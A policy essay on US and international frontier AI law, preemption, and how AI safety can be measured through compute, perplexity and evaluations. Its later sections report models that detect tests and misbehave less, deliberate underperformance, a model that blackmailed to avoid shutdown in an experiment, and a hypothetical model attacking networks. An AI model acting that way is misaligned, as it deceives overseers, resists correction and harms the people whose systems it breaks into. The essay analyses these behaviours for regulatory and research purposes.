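State officials have resorted to older laws. Alabama has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI under consumer protection law in August, after several states demanded that the company stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face hack. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to share a technical report with governments and publish its findings. California's attorney general is also investigating, according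 to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California's attorney general could still sue under SB 53 if OpenAI broke its own framework during the test, because a framework has to cover risks from internal use. This applies even though the breach itself was not reportable. In February, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had already accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety plan. OpenAI denied this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged lapse was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

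Wiener and Bores seem to have noticed the gap in their laws. On September 4, they and Illinois legislator Daniel Didech asked the leading companies to agree on a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They would have had less need to ask if their laws already required safe testing.

### Britain's missing law and South Korea's quick one

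A legislature can fail to act even when it could pass a law easily. In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models. With a huge majority in the House of Commons and no recess or filibuster in the way, it could have passed a bill in months, but more than two years later Parliament has passed no such law. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

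Earlier versions of South Korea's AI Basic Act failed in the previous National Assembly. The Assembly that took office in mid-2024 merged 19 bills into the act and passed it that December, less than two weeks after impeaching the president. The law took effect in January 2026. It promotes the AI industry, regulates high-impact uses and adds safety duties for very large models. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

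### Who should write the rules

One argument for letting the states lead is that they have passed laws and Congress has not. A federal law that overrides state laws could leave the country with weaker rules, or none if the federal agency did little. Some conservatives make this argument too. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, quoted in WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, credits Texas, Florida and Utah with holding technology companies accountable while Congress "essentially fiddled".

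States can also learn from each other. California and New York dropped their audit requirements, but Illinois adopted one. Other states can copy the Illinois audits if they prove useful, and only Illinois has to repeal them if they turn out to be expensive paperwork. A few states can also protect the whole country. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Developers are unlikely to train a separate model with less care for the other 47. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

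One of the best arguments against state leadership is that people in Texas did not elect the California legislators whose rules shape the models they use. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a center-left technology industry group, complained to NPR about "a creep of blue state laws". A catastrophic cyberattack would also cross state borders. State emergency and financial agencies have little access to classified intelligence about foreign hackers or biological weapons, and they cannot negotiate with China. The federal government has that access and can negotiate. It is also better placed to block a dangerous model, which no state law now allows.

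Companies worry most about conflicting rules. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, said they could not survive with "a framework for 50 different states". State rules on frontier safety mostly do not conflict yet. Heron's developer could write one framework for California, New York and Illinois, report every incident within 72 hours, and hire one auditor. But the worry is reasonable, because New York's new office can add its own rules and each new state law could define terms differently.

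State legislators evidently accept the argument when it applies to cities. California's law overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and the Illinois law allows only the state to regulate frontier models.

### The industry's $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. S&P Global (2025) cites the same figure for a ten-year pause on state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

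About $561 billion of the total, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the CCIA expects if businesses adopt AI faster. If state laws slow adoption by half as much as the CCIA assumes, most of that revenue shrinks by about half. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. The CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, and only a few address frontier safety. A law that makes a handful of very large developers publish safety plans has little effect on whether other businesses buy AI software. The estimate may be useful in an argument about rules for businesses that use AI, but it is almost no evidence about overriding SB 53.

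### From a moratorium to a federal floor

The first serious attempt at preemption would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and House Republicans tried to add a ten-year moratorium on those laws to a large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The idea was less unpopular than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal after compromise negotiations collapsed.

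Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of "50 State Regulatory Regimes", as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Congress passed the defense bill without preemption.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. The administration directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah as well, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Democratic states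 still enacted AI laws. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework it sent on March 20, 2026. Congress would still have to write the standard, and Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued that any preemption would need votes from both parties.

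Obernolte and Trahan's June draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year override of state rules on how companies build models. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the override to three subjects. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States would keep their rules on how people use AI and their laws that protect minors or apply to every business. Their attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and enforce the federal law.

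Trahan's November 19 revision changed this to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Heron's developer would have to follow the federal law and then check whether Illinois or New York required more.

The revision will also need a way to decide which law is stronger. If the federal law required a better audit than Illinois does but allowed a week to report incidents, a court could compare the two laws as a whole, or it could keep the state's 72-hour deadline and discard its audit rule. Trahan has not released the full text, which might settle this.

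The state laws contain a possible compromise on federal preemption. California and New York can let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, but only if that law also requires independent audits. A strong enough federal law could eliminate most of the duplicate paperwork without preempting the states. Companies may not want to rely on this, because each state would decide whether the federal law qualified.

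### How to tell whether the laws reduce risk

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the main duties in New York and Illinois have not begun. It is too early to say whether any of these laws has made a catastrophe less likely, but some evidence should be available soon.

From January 1, 2027, California's emergency office must publish annual reports on critical safety incidents that combine the incidents and leave out company names. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because the Hugging Face breach would not have counted as a critical safety incident. Researchers could learn more by listing every serious incident that later became public through journalists, victims or whistleblowers, and asking the state how many of them developers had reported on time. The system would be working if developers had reported most of them, but the state would need a broader definition of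 a critical safety incident if it had learned about them from the news.

Enforcement would be stronger evidence that these laws change what developers do. A $1 million fine would hardly hurt a company with billions in revenue, but a court ruling that a developer broke its own framework could make other developers take theirs more seriously. The EU's proceedings, if they open, will show whether a regulator can use a frontier law to change how companies test their models. If OpenAI or Anthropic changed its containment rules in response to the Commission's questions, that would be an early sign that regulators can do this.

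It is harder to tell whether the laws change what companies do, because the most careful developers had published frameworks before any law required them. The best evidence would come from companies that had published little. If their testing and security improved soon after SB 53 took effect, while those of the early adopters stayed about the same, the law probably contributed. OpenAI's behavior is more ambiguous. A month after the breach, it backed SB 53 as a way to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", but one expert told Fortune (2026) that the company's request might also create an obstacle for its competitors. A better sign would be a developer that delayed a release because its framework required it to, and disclosed this in the report that SB 53 makes it publish.

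## Whether AI safety can be measured well enough to regulate

A transparency law such as California's SB 53 can work without a safety test, because it punishes a developer for breaking its own promises. But a standard that Heron could pass or fail needs a measurement that an inspector can repeat. Legislators have three main candidates: the computation used to train a model, the model's skill at predicting text, and evaluations, in which testers give the model tasks and record what it does. The first two each produce a single number, but neither measures safety. Evaluations can examine dangerous behavior directly, but their results are harder to trust.

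### Training compute

To estimate training compute, multiply 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of tokens (the words or parts of words it trains on). For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from its mistake. If Heron had one trillion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, the sum would be:

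6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations

That is just over the 10^26 threshold in California's law. If the developer had stopped at 16.6 trillion tokens, Heron would have fallen just under the threshold and been almost as capable.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If Heron used 100 billion of its trillion parameters per token, its training would take about 10^25 operations. That total would slightly exceed the European Union's threshold but be only about a tenth of California's.

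Compute still has practical advantages as a measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that it correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper recommends compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Legislators have mostly used it that way since Biden's executive order of October 2023, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) identifies as the first working example.

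Even as a filter, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of pretraining doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 by early 2028 at the faster rate, or by late 2030 at the slower one. An agency would therefore not know how quickly to lower its threshold.

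The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) notes that distillation creates a loophole. Heron's developer could use Heron's answers to train a smaller model, Heron Mini, with perhaps 10^24 operations, and pass on much of the hacking skill. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would close this loophole by counting all the operations a developer uses to produce the final system, so Heron's operations would count toward Heron Mini's total. But a rival that trained on Heron's answers might still escape, because it would not have performed Heron's operations itself.

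Developers also improve models after pretraining, for example by rewarding them for solving problems. California's law counts this later training, but no training threshold counts the computation a model uses when someone runs it. Heron's developer could let it work on a break-in for 100 times as long without increasing its training compute, and it might then succeed where it used to fail.

### Perplexity

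OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a measure of what training achieved instead of what it cost. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to each token in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is about 4. The model's average uncertainty was therefore about the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would score 1.

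OpenAI reports the average before taking the exponential and calls this average log-perplexity. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, except Microsoft's, which Mowshowitz relays.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
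| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | — |
| OpenAI model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown new abilities |

Pachocki argues that the measure will stay useful as models improve. Tests written for GPT-3 became useless once GPT-4 could answer nearly everything on them, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. The measure would also keep working if AI took over most of the research, because it doesn't depend on who or what designed the model. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits, according to Mowshowitz.

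But the scores depend heavily on the test text. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code, and a model trained mostly on novels would do badly on that even if it were very clever. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI has little of this test data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may partly result from how it was measured.

The way a model divides text also affects its perplexity. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappiness" a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 each and has a perplexity of 4, although both predicted the word equally well. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it used the same test text and divided it the same way. For comparisons with other labs, Microsoft's AI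 chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring bits per byte, which spreads a model's uncertainty over the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models would then score 4 bits over 11 one-byte letters, or about 0.36 bits per byte.

A legal limit on capability would also change how developers behave. They now want low perplexity scores, but the limit would set a minimum score, so a developer close to it would want its model to look worse. It could make the model's predictions artificially less confident, which raises perplexity without removing any of the model's knowledge. An inspector could detect and correct for this with full access to the model, but not with the final score alone.

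Perplexity fails to measure much of the progress it is supposed to track. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart, because OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely after pretraining. Most of those gains would not have triggered a limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score.

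Even a perfect version would measure capability, not safety. Heron's developer could make two products from the same base model, one that refused to attack networks and one that attacked them on request, and both would have the same base model score. A regulator might use the score to decide when to look more carefully. But nobody can yet predict which abilities will appear at which score, and Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

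### What an evaluation can establish

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic prefers to set limits by testing what models can do, although it has not named a specific alternative to perplexity. Capability evaluations test whether Heron can break into a network. Safety evaluations test whether it will do so when it shouldn't, and whether its safeguards stop users who ask it to break in.

A capability evaluation is most convincing when the model succeeds. If Heron breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network, it can break into networks like that one. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions, and someone else may succeed with the same model a month after release.

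Safety evaluations have the opposite difficulty, because they try to show that something won't happen. If testers run Heron 300 times and it never attacks a live network, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But if customers gave Heron a million tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 attacks daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million runs without an attack, and those runs would be informative only if the test tasks resembled the ones customers set.

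Safety evaluations often don't reliably show how AI will behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations are less accurate for groups of agents than for single models. This is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face breach involved about 700 agents. Booz Allen's head of AI said in Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that many evaluations don't measure how much a model's answers vary when users phrase a request differently.

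Still, evaluations can narrow the range of reasonable worries. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. That is useful to know, even though it might not be true of later models.

### Models that notice the test

Language models may recognize when they are being tested, which makes their safety harder to measure. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and that they misbehaved less when they believed this. By 2026 the problem had grown. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement quoted by NPR, that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching them.

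Suppose Heron attacks a live network in 4% of the runs that it treats as real and in none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the testers will see attacks in only 0.4% of runs. A standard with a 1% limit would pass Heron, although its real rate is four times that. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 0.4% figure without bringing it closer to the real rate.

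Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial remedy. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that models often leave out things that influenced their answers, and Pachocki expects current auditing methods to become even less effective.

These findings cast more doubt on safety evaluations than on capability evaluations. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test looks the same as a safe one. But if a model breaks into a test network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A model could hide a skill by failing deliberately, but that seems harder to keep up across many testers and methods. For now, regulators can put more weight on evidence that a model is dangerous than on evidence that it is safe.

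### Who could do the checking

CAISI would be the obvious tester in the United States. It can work with the intelligence agencies on threats that no private company may study in detail, but its budget is very small. Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded, but Britain has no frontier AI law, so the institute depends on companies to give it access voluntarily.

Private testers have the same problem, and they often have very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but that it got four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a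 release.

Twenty business days is about four weeks, close to the 30 days the Trump administration already expects some developers to wait. A law could therefore give testers enough time without delaying the leading American models much longer than they are delayed now.

Finding enough testers would be harder. NPR reports an estimate that there are only a few dozen testing organizations worldwide, and all six companies in the White House accord need an auditor by the end of December. A proper evaluation needs experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

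The testers' independence can therefore be questioned even when they take no money from the labs. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, doesn't accept payment from them. But Curi reports that one of its lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials consider evaluators too close to the companies. A large consulting firm might have fewer personal ties to the labs but more commercial ones. Accenture, for example, now has evaluators working inside Anthropic and also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

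The more familiar conflict of interest is that developers pay their evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling bonds could shop for an agency that would give them a good rating. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic supports. The fund would work best if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

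In September 2026 California became the first state to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that require auditors to register from 2029, bar those with conflicts of interest, and create a voluntary state credential for independent verification organizations. Governor Newsom then ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. The laws don't require developers to get an audit, though an audit may help a developer defend itself against a lawsuit. They also can't make auditing a mature discipline, so a registered auditor with no conflicts may still use a poor test.

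### Whether safety testing is a pseudoscience

David Sacks calls outside assessments a pseudoscience. A pseudoscience resembles a science but lacks the practices that let scientists find their own mistakes, such as control groups, predictions made in advance and independent repetition. Some AI safety research fits that definition well.

In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reviewed tests of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users or developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of the tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated claims. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers thought they had taught apes sign language. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid a shutdown. The researchers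 had repeatedly tried to get the model to resort to blackmail.

Ordinary benchmarks have problems too. Jurnalul's *Experții găsesc defecte în sute de teste care verifică siguranța* reports that researchers from the institute and several universities found weaknesses in almost all of the more than 440 they examined. If a law made such tests binding, officials could delay a harmless model because of a contrived story while a dangerous one passed. Developers would also have to wait in line for their results. Sacks calls this a "DMV for AI" and warns that aviation and drug approvals take years, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

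This criticism applies much less to capability tests. A break-in leaves records that another team can check, and models have broken into real companies, not just contrived test scenarios. Even the blackmail experiment showed what a model could do under pressure, though it gave little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Researchers responded to the failures of the ape studies by adopting better controls, and they continued to study animal minds.

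Sacks's critics also reply that other regulators started with imperfect tests. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, argued that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. History supports at least the claim that tests improve with use. The US drug law of 1938 came a decade before a British trial of streptomycin helped establish the randomized trial as the way to test a medicine.

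Aviation regulators once relied on a misleading safety test. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. A section of the fuselage had survived thousands of pressure cycles in earlier testing, but engineers had first exposed it to unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal around its weak points. This made the test section tougher than the aircraft in service, much as an AI model can behave better when it detects a test than it does with customers. Investigators found the cause by repeatedly pressurizing a whole Comet in a water tank, and regulators tightened their requirements.

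This history is good evidence that regulation need not wait for perfect tests. It is less reassuring about catastrophic risk, because investigators learned from air crashes that killed dozens of people at a time and left wreckage to examine. AI models, unlike aircraft parts, can also change their behavior when they recognize a test. The precedents justify starting with today's tests of hacking ability and containment, where mistakes are likely to be visible and survivable. But they don't show that passing a test for scheming would make a superintelligent model safe to release.

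### A number in the statute, or an agency that sets it

Every available measure will need revision, so Congress has to decide who may revise it. It could write a training compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, into the statute. Developers would then know whether the law covered them, and no official could change the threshold to punish one company or help another. But only a new law could correct it, and the 2026 record suggests that could take a long time.

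If Congress let an agency set the threshold, the agency could respond to a new training method within months. But an administration that disliked regulation could abuse that power by setting the threshold so high that no model reached it. CAISI, the most likely agency, may be exposed to such pressure, given the recent request that its officials report informally to the White House. Congress would have to spell out the agency's power clearly, because judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws after a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

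The European Union has combined the two. Its AI Act sets a 10^25 threshold, but the European Commission can change that number and can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. Under a similar American law, Heron would face testing automatically because of its training compute, and the agency could add Heron Mini if evaluators found that it hacked nearly as well. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, although the power to lower it would be more useful.

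Congress could put the compute threshold and the duty to undergo testing in the statute and leave the tests themselves to an agency. The agency would have to review the tests every year and publish its reasons for any change. If it missed a deadline, the old rules would stay in force. Congress could also cover companies by how much they spend on AI, as FRONTIER partly does. This would avoid much of the difficulty of measuring individual models, but it would miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

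The agency would also need to decide when a developer had crossed a threshold. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* shows why this decision shouldn't be left to the developer. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the arrival of each new generation of models, but it doesn't precisely define a generational improvement or specify how many months the faster pace must last. A company under competitive pressure could interpret those terms in its own favor.

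### Signs that the tests are ready

How accurate a test has to be depends on what happens to a model that fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the next 200 frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. It would fail 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and pass 2 dangerous ones. If failing meant a ban, most of the banned models would be safe. Requiring a few more weeks of examination for models that fail would be reasonable, since the test would catch most of the dangerous models and only a tenth of the safe ones would be delayed.

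Regulators could check how accurate safety tests are by having a developer secretly train a model to misbehave in certain situations, mix it with ordinary models, and ask auditors to find it. In a small trial of this kind in 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Before Congress lets a test block a release, auditors should be able to find most faults planted in current models without wrongly flagging many normal ones.

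Independent teams should also reach the same verdict on a model without seeing each other's work. Results should hardly change when testers replace an obviously artificial scenario with one built from real company records. If Heron misbehaves ten times as often in the realistic version, the artificial test mostly measures whether Heron detects that it is being tested.

The hardest test for safety evaluations is predicting incidents after release. Before each release, evaluators could record how often they expect the model to cause particular kinds of incident, then compare their forecasts with what happened over the next six months. Repeatedly accurate forecasts would be a strong answer to Sacks. But the comparison would require complete incident reports, and no American law yet requires developers to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.
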